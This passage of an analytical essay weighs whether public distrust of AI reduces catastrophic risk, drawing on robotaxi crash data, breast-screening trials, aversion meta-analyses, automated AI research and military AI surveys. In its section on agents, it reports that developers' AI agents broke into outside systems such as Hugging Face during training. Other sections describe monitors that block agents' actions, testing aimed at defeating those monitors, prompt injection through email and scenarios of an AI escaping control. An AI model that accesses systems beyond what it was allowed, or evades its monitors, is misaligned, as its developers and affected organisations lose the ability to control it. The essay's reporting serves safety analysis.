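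Caution does not always help the reckless competitor, either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo was reportedly careful about safety and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the companies' attitudes to safety helped cause these results. But four companies are a small sample, and they competed in a market where officials could take an unsafe car off the road, while no authority has similar power over a country that uses unsafe AI.

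### What institutions did with 2023 to 2026

From ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to the autumn of 2026, AI was widely known but far from fully adopted. How institutions used those almost four years is the best evidence of how they would use more time.

Governments used some of the time well. In May 2024, Bernardi and colleagues reported that Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded the previous year, was not getting access to frontier models before their release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year competition to build AI systems that repair software. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones.

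Other work stalled. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 but later postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, one of the defences Toner recommends. In May 2025, President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace those rules, but they missed the deadline.

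Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". By 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that people on both sides of the argument support, such as audits and legal protection for independent safety researchers. They blame a system in which many bodies must cooperate and any of several can block the others. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order more easily than get thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to improve their defences.

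More time would therefore help some institutions and not others. The people writing the European standards were making progress and could probably finish with another year. Deadlock, not a lack of time, kept Congress from requiring audits, so another year of the same deadlock would produce nothing. In a discouraging precedent that Bernardi and colleagues cite, society took decades to adopt measures against smoking after people widely understood its dangers.

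Slower adoption might also reduce the pressure on governments to act. They paid much more attention to AI after ChatGPT spread, and they might have waited longer if it had spread slowly. Suppose a government has 24 months to prepare for some use of AI, and distrust gives it another 12. If officials feel less urgency and work at two thirds of the pace, they will get only as much done in 36 months as they would have in 24. Political pressure from people who distrust AI could prevent this, but only if they demand preparation as well as delay.

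### When delay helps

Delay is most useful where a harm would be hard to reverse and people can learn about it before AI is in wide use. Schools come close to meeting both conditions. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to withdraw chatbots from secondary education even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. If most schools in a district hold back for a year while a few try chatbots in some classes, the district can compare the results before it commits itself. But somebody has to pay for the comparison, and the district needs the authority to act on it. If nobody collects the results, the district will have waited a year without learning anything.

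Waiting is harder to justify where AI causes little damage and users can easily drop it. A shop that tries using a chatbot to answer customers' emails will find out within weeks whether it works, and can go back to answering them by hand.

Delaying attackers' access to dangerous capabilities helps protect hospitals and power grids, but defenders should adopt AI quickly wherever it helps them. Slower public adoption reduces dangers inside AI companies only if it cuts investment enough to slow the development of new models, or leads to rules that apply to developers before they release a model.

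## What does distrust cost?

Distrust leads to avoidable deaths when it keeps people from using an AI system that does a dangerous job better than humans do. Driverless taxis are the best-documented case. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers in the same cities, yet most American drivers fear self-driving cars. The harm in medicine is harder to establish, since most people seem willing to accept AI alongside a doctor. Delaying driverless taxis or AI that reads medical scans may not change the chance of a global catastrophe at all, though even a slight reduction in that chance could outweigh a large amount of harm.

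### Taxis that crash less than people

By June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
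| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone, while Waymo's cars had about 180. Many of the people spared were outside the car. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Someone who refuses a driverless taxi and drives instead may therefore be endangering other people who have no say in her choice.

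Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but it must report its crashes to federal regulators, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Its method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the kinds of crash that automated cars have, reports that one of these papers found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The advantage has therefore held while the distance driven grew almost fortyfold.

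Outside researchers have reached a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The sample was small, with 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026), and the results varied by city. The crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though Austin had too few crashes to support a firm conclusion (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

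Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90%, but it covers only crashes with injuries and uses a human benchmark weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. Estimates of how much safer the cars are depend a good deal on which crashes are counted.

Other drivers seem to cause most of the serious crashes that remain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's cars made mistakes mostly by being too cautious. One car strayed onto a freeway it was not qualified to use and stopped in the right-hand lane, and a driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the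 back of cars driven by humans, even though stopping unexpectedly might cause rear-end collisions.

InsideEVs reports that in a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 61% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, 26% were unsure and 13% trusted them. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable over those years with robotaxis and fully automated private cars, but more comfortable with automated trains.

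*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reviews research that suggests why people may reject an automated car even if it drives more safely than the average person. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that beats the average driver does not impress them. They also want an automated car to be much safer than a human driver before they accept it, and they are more outraged when a machine causes harm. Reminding them how badly other people drive may not help. In their own analysis, Rafe and Das found that people who worried about local driving rated AI drivers slightly higher but were less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

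The drivers who think themselves better than average can fairly object to the benchmark, because it includes drunk and sleepy drivers, and a careful person in a new car would do better. But Waymo also cites a comparison made with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars with human drivers.

### From crash rates to lives

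About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. Suppose distrust keeps driverless cars' share of all driving five percentage points lower than it would otherwise be, and that the cars cut deaths by 80% in the driving they take over. On these assumptions, both of which are uncertain, distrust leads to about 1,470 additional deaths a year (36,640 × 0.05 × 0.8).

Waymo has not driven far enough to show whether it reduces deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause roughly three deaths over 271 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove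 off.

The comparison also leaves out freeways and snow. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how the cars deal with construction sites. Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In November, federal regulators opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Zipper (2026) says in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers* that the answer is still unknown. That seems too cautious for injuries on city streets, but it is fair for deaths and driving in general.

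As for the five percentage points, nobody has shown that distrust limits the growth of driverless taxis. Waymo's total distance in Phoenix rose by a third in the first half of 2026, from 68.6 million to 92.1 million miles. A taxi company can fill its cars for years with the minority who are willing to ride. Fear would limit growth more once the company needed everyone else as riders, or if frightened voters persuaded a city or state to keep the cars out.

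### The price of waiting for better cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the consequences of keeping self-driving cars off the road until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* summarises their comparison of 500 scenarios for when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how quickly they improve. One policy allowed the cars on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and two stricter policies required them to be 75% or 90% safer.

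The permissive policy of introducing autonomous vehicles sooner saved more lives in nearly every scenario in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

Very little of that gain would come from cars being 10% safer than humans at the start. If self-driving cars did a tenth of American driving and were 10% safer than humans, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year, based on 2025 road deaths. If they were 80% safer, they would prevent about 2,900. The largest totals therefore depend on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are in use. If developers could improve them just as quickly with simulations and human safety drivers, waiting would lead to far fewer additional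 deaths.

Early release could also set the technology back. Cruise lost its permits in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cars that were only 10% safer than humans would have many more serious crashes than Waymo's do, and each could prompt a ban. GHSA, which represents state highway safety offices, argues that people should judge these cars on data from millions of miles rather than a single viral video. That is good advice, but a forecast of lives saved has to account for people who judge the cars by the video anyway.

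RAND's question of whether to wait for cars much safer than human drivers is largely out of date for Waymo. Its cars are already more than 75% safer on injury crashes, so people who avoid them can no longer say they are waiting for such a car, unless they mean one with a proven record on deaths.

### Scans, and who reads them

The Swedish breast screening trial MASAI provides some of the best evidence on medical AI. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support, in which a model first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with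 5.0 under standard screening. Screening with AI support also required 44% fewer readings, with no significant increase in false alarms.

A health service that refused this system would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening for every million women. The number of extra deaths would be smaller, because doctors would find some of the cancers later and still treat them, and others might never have done any harm. Refusing the system would also take more of radiologists' time, which matters in any country that is short of them.

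The trial did not test AI on its own, and few Americans say they want that. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 81% said they would want both an AI and a human to read their scans, which is what the Swedish system would have given them. Another 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI, so 95% wanted a human involved and 84% wanted AI involved. Refusing AI altogether was more common among people with household incomes under $50,000, 20% of whom wanted only a human, than among people with higher incomes (8–10%).

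Pew Research Center (2026) found that 81% of Americans would want to be told if AI analysed their scans. In the same survey, 54% thought they had little or no say over whether their doctors used AI.

Insisting on a human can still lead to worse results, depending on what the human does. Suppose a model finds 90 of every 100 cancers, a radiologist finds 80, and their misses are unrelated. Only two cancers are missed by both, so together they could find 98. But 18 of those 98 are cancers only the model flagged. If the radiologist has the final say and dismisses half of those 18 as false alarms, the pair finds 89, one fewer than the model alone. Quinnipiac did not specify in its question whether the human would have the final say.

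Other surveys suggest more resistance. The ASCO Post describes a survey of 10,035 people, mostly men, in which 15.1% trusted AI at least as much as a human expert to give a diagnosis. However, Medical Economics (2026) reports that people reacted more favourably to a specific tool for detecting cervical cancer than to AI diagnosis in general. A hospital introducing such a tool may therefore meet less opposition than general surveys imply.

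Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% of American adults were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024, while 51% had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. Since 51% exceeds 42%, at least 9% of adults had relied on AI in this way despite not being open to it in their care. Distrust of this kind can keep people from using AI that a doctor would check without protecting them from unchecked AI advice.

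### When aversion is a mistake

These costs arise only if people reject AI that is at least as good as the human alternative. Avoiding a worse system is sensible, and a good deal of measured aversion seems to be of that kind. *Not all AI is created equal*, the meta-analysis of consumers' responses to AI, compared studies by how well the AI performed relative to the human:

| AI's performance | Mean d | Approximate 95% interval | Effect sizes |
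|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than the human | −0.53 | −0.75 to −0.31 | 28 |
| Equal | −0.23 | −0.35 to −0.11 | 102 |
| Better | −0.11 | −0.31 to 0.09 | 35 |

People minded the AI much more when it was worse than the human than when it was better, a statistically significant difference. But they did not distinguish between the two cases well enough to avoid losses. When the AI was better, someone who cared only about accuracy would prefer it, which would give a clearly positive d. The estimate is instead close to zero and slightly negative, and it is imprecise enough to be compatible with an aversion as strong as the average across all the studies.

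The middle row is closer to pure aversion, since people preferred the human even though the AI was just as good. That preference doesn't reduce accuracy, and it may not be a mistake if they value talking to a person or having someone to hold responsible.

Most of the effects, 275 of the 440, are missing from the table because the researchers could not classify the AI's performance. People outside the laboratory usually have similar trouble judging how well an AI performs, so wariness can be reasonable. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver.

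Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 99% chance that a driverless taxi crashes 80% less often than a human driver, and a 1% chance that it crashes 1,000 times as often, as Autoware did in those tests. The taxi's expected crash rate is then about ten times a human driver's (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1,000), so she is right to refuse the ride. If an inspector she trusts has ruled out the bad system, she should accept it. If she refuses a taxi that is in fact the safer kind, she misses a safer ride only because she lacks information that somebody else could have given her.

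### How much safety would pay for a delay

Suppose a technology would save 10,000 lives a year and distrust delays it by two years. The delay leads to 20,000 deaths that the technology would have prevented. The total is the same if the technology spreads slowly, because the delay pushes back every stage of its adoption by two years. The total would be lower if the developers used the time to improve the technology.

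A defender of distrust can set against this the chance of a catastrophe. Counting only lives, the delay pays if

reduction in the probability of catastrophe > lives lost to delay / lives lost in the catastrophe

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Reduction needed to justify 20,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 percentage points |
| 100 million | 0.02 percentage points |
| 1 billion | 0.002 percentage points |
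| 8 billion | 0.00025 percentage points |

For a catastrophe that would kill one billion people, delay is justified if it lowers the probability by more than 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000. People who also count the future generations that human extinction would prevent will accept an even smaller reduction. Someone who thinks AI could cause such a disaster can therefore agree with the whole case for driverless cars and medical AI and still favour delay.

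But if delaying this technology doesn't change the probability of a catastrophe, the delay is never worthwhile, however many people the catastrophe would kill. Fewer driverless taxi rides in Phoenix would probably not make an engineered pandemic less likely or help anyone keep control of a frontier model. Slower adoption affects frontier development only indirectly, mostly through investment.

A defender might answer that we cannot be sure the effect is zero. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and otherwise it has no effect. The expected reduction is 0.001 points, half of what is needed. If the chance is 10%, it is five times what is needed. Nobody could choose between these two beliefs on the available evidence, so the result depends mostly on the view of the link they started with. They would also have to subtract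 the chance that delay makes a catastrophe more likely, for instance by keeping defensive tools out of hospitals and power companies.

More lives are lost if the same distrust holds back many technologies at once. If it delays 50 technologies of this size, the loss is a million lives, and the reduction in the risk of a billion deaths needed to offset it rises to 0.1 percentage points. A rule that delayed only the dangerous uses could provide the same safety with far fewer lives lost to delay.

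### How long Australians would wait

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a University of Queensland survey that asked 933 Australians about a trade of this kind. It found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI development by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Even 50-year delays had majority support. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

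The ten-year delay easily passes the break-even test. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points saves 45 million lives on average. The delay is then worthwhile unless advanced AI would have saved more than 4.5 million lives a year.

A 50-year delay that achieved the same reduction is more doubtful, because it would save lives overall only if AI would have saved fewer than 900,000 lives a year. About 60 million people die each year worldwide, so if AI would have prevented one death in 60, the delay would lose more lives than it saved. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the limit is roughly eight times higher, and the majority's answer looks much better.

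The survey is weak support for distrust as a safety margin, because respondents were asked about delaying development and told that the delay would greatly reduce risk. People who avoid chatbots or driverless taxis have no such assurance. A respondent could consistently support the ten-year delay and still want AI to read her mammogram next week.

The respondents also don't seem to want to avoid AI permanently. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe, but nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. Noetel concludes that adoption will rise when AI becomes trustworthy, not because of campaigns about its benefits. If he is right, tests that find dangerous systems could also reduce the harm from distrust by giving people grounds to use the safe ones.

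## Does distrust fall where the catastrophic risks are?

Public distrust mostly does not fall where the catastrophic risks are. People resist AI most strongly in transport, law and welfare, where a failure would rarely kill more than a few people at once. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a million people, the smallest size in the break-even table. The catastrophes that safety researchers fear most would come through AI companies, attackers or armed forces, all of which can use AI without the public accepting it first. The fourth premise of the safety-margin argument, that distrust falls on the uses that matter, is therefore weak for the largest harms. Distrustful people have more influence over these dangers as voters than as customers, though so far they have used their political influence mainly against data centres.

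### Where people resist AI most

*Not all AI is created equal*, the meta-analysis of consumers' responses to AI, sorted its studies by field of use:

| Field | Mean d | Approximate 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | −0.80 | −1.51 to −0.09 | 7 |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 | −0.71 to −0.19 | 28 |
| Social welfare | −0.40 | −0.50 to −0.30 | 15 |
| Investing and finance | −0.26 | −0.48 to −0.04 | 60 |
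| Healthcare | −0.19 | −0.39 to 0.01 | 55 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | −0.18 | −0.30 to −0.06 | 81 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 | −0.24 to 0.00 | 167 |

The transport estimate fits the surveys in which most American drivers fear self-driving cars. But it rests on only seven effect sizes, and the true average could be anywhere from slight to very strong aversion. The difference between it and the estimate for operations and management is not statistically significant. The firmest result is that people are more averse to AI in law and public safety and in social welfare than in operations and management, because those differences are statistically significant.

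Aversion in these fields can still guard against large harms. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used a crude automated calculation rather than modern AI, unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients in the late 2010s. More suspicion of automated decisions might have stopped it sooner. But the government was able to end the scheme and refund the money, though it could not undo all the harm.

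Cade Massey suspected that aversion rises with the stakes, but the meta-analysis only weakly supports this. The mean d was −0.28 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.17 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since these were studies of consumers, the consequences presumably fell mostly on the person using the AI or subject to its decision, rather than on society at large.

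The table doesn't cover AI research, computer security or weapons. Consumer researchers had little reason to study them, because consumers don't choose, for example, whether a human or an AI designs the next AI model. The meta-analysis can't show how averse people would be to using AI in these fields. A more useful question for each such use is whether anyone who distrusts AI must approve it.

### AI research inside the companies

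A developer can use a new model for its own research without offering it to customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and says this could eventually lead to a system that designs its own successor. Anthropic has also warned that such automation could speed up progress and make increasingly capable systems harder to understand or control.

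In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. "Leads" is level 4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. Anthropic calculated the figures from its own records, including staff messages, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

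METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined the effect on the pace of progress by studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff over 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press report. METR put the figure between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate may be too high because the benchmarks measure tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

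The models involved were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so nobody outside Anthropic had to accept them. The article also reports that benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Over a full year, that range would mean six to 22 months of extra progress at the old pace. The generous estimate of how long distrust had delayed AI use among American adults was about ten months. Faster progress leaves society further behind the frontier rather than cancelling that delay.

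Only distrust among Anthropic's own managers and researchers could have stopped this. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence of the company's actual speedup, but they suggest that staff were not averse to using the model.

Anthropic does build some distrust into its procedures. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that means over 21,000 were blocked, though some of these were probably harmless. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached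 a human.

If they work, these checks could do more to prevent an accident in the laboratory than the public's reluctance to use chatbots. In March 2026, METR tested the monitoring by trying to defeat it (METR, *Featured Research*). In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey.

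Ordinary users have little chance to notice when this kind of progress becomes dangerous. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI was finding that its model improvements hardly mattered to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions older models could already answer. The largest advances that year were in AI agents for programming, which most people never use. Someone who judges AI by its film recommendations won't see the benefits or risks of those advances.

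### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI developers' own agents got into other organisations' computer systems during tests or training. In the best-known case, OpenAI found that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and it paused some training (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI later promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI and disclosed six cases at the outset (The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*).

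The agents were not serving customers at the time. If everyone had stopped using ChatGPT that week, the agents could still have reached Hugging Face. Better isolation of the test systems might have stopped them, but that was OpenAI's decision.

The incidents were far from catastrophic, and OpenAI was able to stop its agents. In a more serious loss of control, an AI system would act against its developer's wishes and nobody could stop it. That could begin in the same way, inside a company and before release.

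Public reluctance might still limit the damage if an AI system escaped its developer. The system could do more harm if banks, power companies and ministries had already connected AI agents to their computers and come to depend on them. An organisation that had kept AI away from its most important equipment would be harder to disrupt through those agents. It would still be exposed to ordinary hacking, and its caution would not make the escape less likely.

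### Attackers and their targets

Criminals and hostile governments can use AI to find flaws in an organisation's software without its cooperation, so a hospital that bans AI on its own computers is still vulnerable to such attacks.

Distrust does help against one kind of cyberattack. If a company gives an AI agent access to its email and files, an attacker can send a message with hidden instructions that the agent may follow. A company that distrusts AI too much to use such an agent can't be attacked this way, but it is still exposed to other attacks, and most attacks don't need an agent.

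Biological misuse would depend even less on public acceptance. If 49 million of a country's 50 million adults refused to use AI, one of the remaining million could still ask a model for help making a pathogen. Public distrust could matter if it led legislators to require developers to refuse such requests or DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

Widespread reluctance to use AI might slightly reduce the number of potential attackers, because some would share it. But someone planning mass murder has probably overcome stronger scruples than that, and a biological attack needs only one capable group.

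### Military AI and people who see more risk

Armed forces answer to governments, so public opinion could restrain them in a way it could not restrain criminals. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines how people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States view military AI. For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each country in January 2026. Respondents rated six uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

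The three non-lethal uses were finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

In all nine countries, people were least willing to accept the system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). All the other uses averaged above 4 in every country. The question about the military system described it as defensive, so an offensive one might have rated lower.

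People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, even of the system that kills without human intervention. The researchers had expected the opposite. The questions about risk covered job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. Each additional point on the risk scale went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, after the researchers adjusted for other attitudes, age, gender and education. This effect was much smaller than that of seeing benefits in AI (0.45) and somewhat smaller than that of favouring military force in general (0.17).

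Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because they expect its enemies to have it. Others may see AI as powerful, capable of both good and harm. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some people may also give high ratings to almost any statement, which would make unrelated scales appear related. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI, which would also fit this rating habit.

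If people do support military AI because they fear falling behind an enemy, convincing them that AI is dangerous could make them more willing to see it used in war. Distrust would then weaken the safety margin in one of the fields where that margin matters most.

The public objects most to machines that kill without human oversight, which are a serious danger. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who reject such machines on principle were less willing than others to accept the autonomous weapon, but about as willing to accept the six uses taken together. Yet AI that recommends targets could also contribute to mass killing if officers under time pressure approve its suggestions without checking them. The human decision may then be little more than a formality, even if voters insist on one.

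The survey did not measure whether governments follow public opinion. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that the United States used AI to select targets in its 2026 air strikes on Iran. They also mention a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, in which the company supplying the models, rather than the public, had sought to restrict their military uses.

### The mismatch

The table below compares aversion to AI with the danger in each field. The ratings of catastrophic potential are judgments of how bad the worst plausible outcome would be, not how likely it is. People who doubt that AI can become much more capable would give lower ratings.

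| Domain | Strength of aversion | Catastrophic potential | Is public acceptance a gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Strong but uncertain (−0.80) | Low | Largely: riders can refuse, and governments can ban the cars |
| Law and public safety | Moderate (−0.45) | Low to moderate | Only through politics |
| Social welfare | Moderate (−0.40) | Low | Only through politics |
| Healthcare | Small (−0.19) | Low | Partly: patients can refuse some uses |
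| Operations and management | Very small (−0.12) | Low for most uses, higher for power grids | Rarely: managers decide |
| Automated AI research | Not measured | High | No: developers decide |
| Cyberattack | Not measured | High | No, though organisations without AI agents avoid some attacks |
| Biological misuse | Not measured | High | No |
| Military use | Greatest for autonomous lethal force | High | Only through politics |
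| Loss of control | Not measured | High | Not at the start, but less reliance could limit the damage |

Customers' refusal to use AI has its most direct effect in transport, where a catastrophe is unlikely. The potential harm is much greater in automated research and biological misuse, but these involve no customer who could refuse. Lower demand could reduce developers' research funding, but the connection is weak.

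The mismatch makes distrust much less valuable as a safety margin, though not necessarily worthless. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people, and only a twentieth of this risk comes from uses that need public acceptance. If distrust halves that part, the total chance falls by 0.025 percentage points. That is more than ten times the reduction needed to justify the 20,000 deaths in the earlier example of one delayed technology, but only a quarter of the reduction needed if the same distrust delayed 50 such technologies.

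### What voters can reach

Defenders of distrust can reply that people do fear catastrophic risks, even if consumer studies don't measure that fear. In the AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune, about eight in ten Americans thought it very important that the government keep AI under human control. But they have no obvious way to act on this worry as customers.

They can act on it as voters, which lets them influence laboratories they can't influence as consumers. California's SB 53, for example, binds developers whether or not the public likes their products. A legislature could go further and require outside testing before a developer uses a new model for its own research. For automated research and military AI, the answers in the table would then depend on what voters demand and whether officials respond. Ghaffary reports that President Trump has rejected new rules and dismissed fears about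 AI as "a hoax".

Voters also have to demand measures that fit the danger. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report from the Washington think tank IFP, supports some preparation now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned policies such as broad bans on new data centres. METR's findings give a reason to share this concern. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. A ban on data centres might eventually slow research by making computing power scarce, but it would not directly restrict how a company uses AI to improve AI.

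Other worries may also crowd out the catastrophic ones. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes the AI policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that child safety and jobs will overwhelm concern about the most advanced models as more voters pay attention to AI. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, rejects Leicht's proposal that safety advocates strike an early deal with the industry, and thinks voters' wish for regulation puts those advocates in a strong position. But he too expects other issues to overshadow worries about frontier models. The November campaigns' emphasis on data centres and electricity bills fits that expectation.

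Public concern may already have made AI companies more open. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic published its automation figures in response to growing worries that AI could move beyond human control. Anthropic also gave METR access to data that outsiders rarely see. But it removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, partly on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. Globaia reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic could do this because the assessment was voluntary. Legislators could make such checks compulsory and decide which results a company may withhold.

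## Do sceptical users catch errors that developers miss?

Users have caught faults that developers missed, but general distrust of AI probably contributed little. In the best-documented cases, people were already using the system, the fault was easy to see, and enough users complained publicly to get a response. Many faults are much harder to see. In one series of experiments, people who never learned the right answers followed a chatbot that was always wrong about as readily as one that was always right.

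Distrust could make AI safer even without slowing its adoption, if millions of sceptical users catch errors that developers miss. Developers can test a model on only a tiny part of what people will ask it. Users will try it on tax forms, rashes and local history, and some will know enough to notice a mistake. If they report it, the developer can fix the fault before someone relies on the model for something more serious.

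### Avoidance and vigilance

Distrust can lead to avoidance, where a person doesn't use a system, or to vigilance, where she uses it and checks what it produces. Avoidance protects her from the system's errors, but she finds none of its faults. Vigilance can protect other people too, if she reports the faults she finds.

Distrust makes users check more answers, but it also reduces the number of users. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot ten questions a day and check 5% of the answers, for a total of 500 checks a day. If distrust drives half of them away, the rest have to check 10% of their answers to keep the total the same.

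People who stop using AI would probably also have checked its answers most, since NORC found that the heaviest users of AI trust it most. Still, many people use AI without much trust in its answers. Whether these users help detect errors depends on what they do with their doubts.

### From error to repair

For a user's doubt to lead to a repair, the system has to make an error, and the user has to check the answer, recognise that it is wrong and report it. The developer then has to respond. Few errors get through all these steps. Suppose a chatbot gives one million answers a day and one in 1,000 is wrong:

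| Step | Assumed rate | If users check 20% | If users check 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers a day | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checked | 20% or 2% | 200 | 20 |
| Recognised as wrong | Half | 100 | 10 |
| Reported | 1% | 1 | 0.1 |

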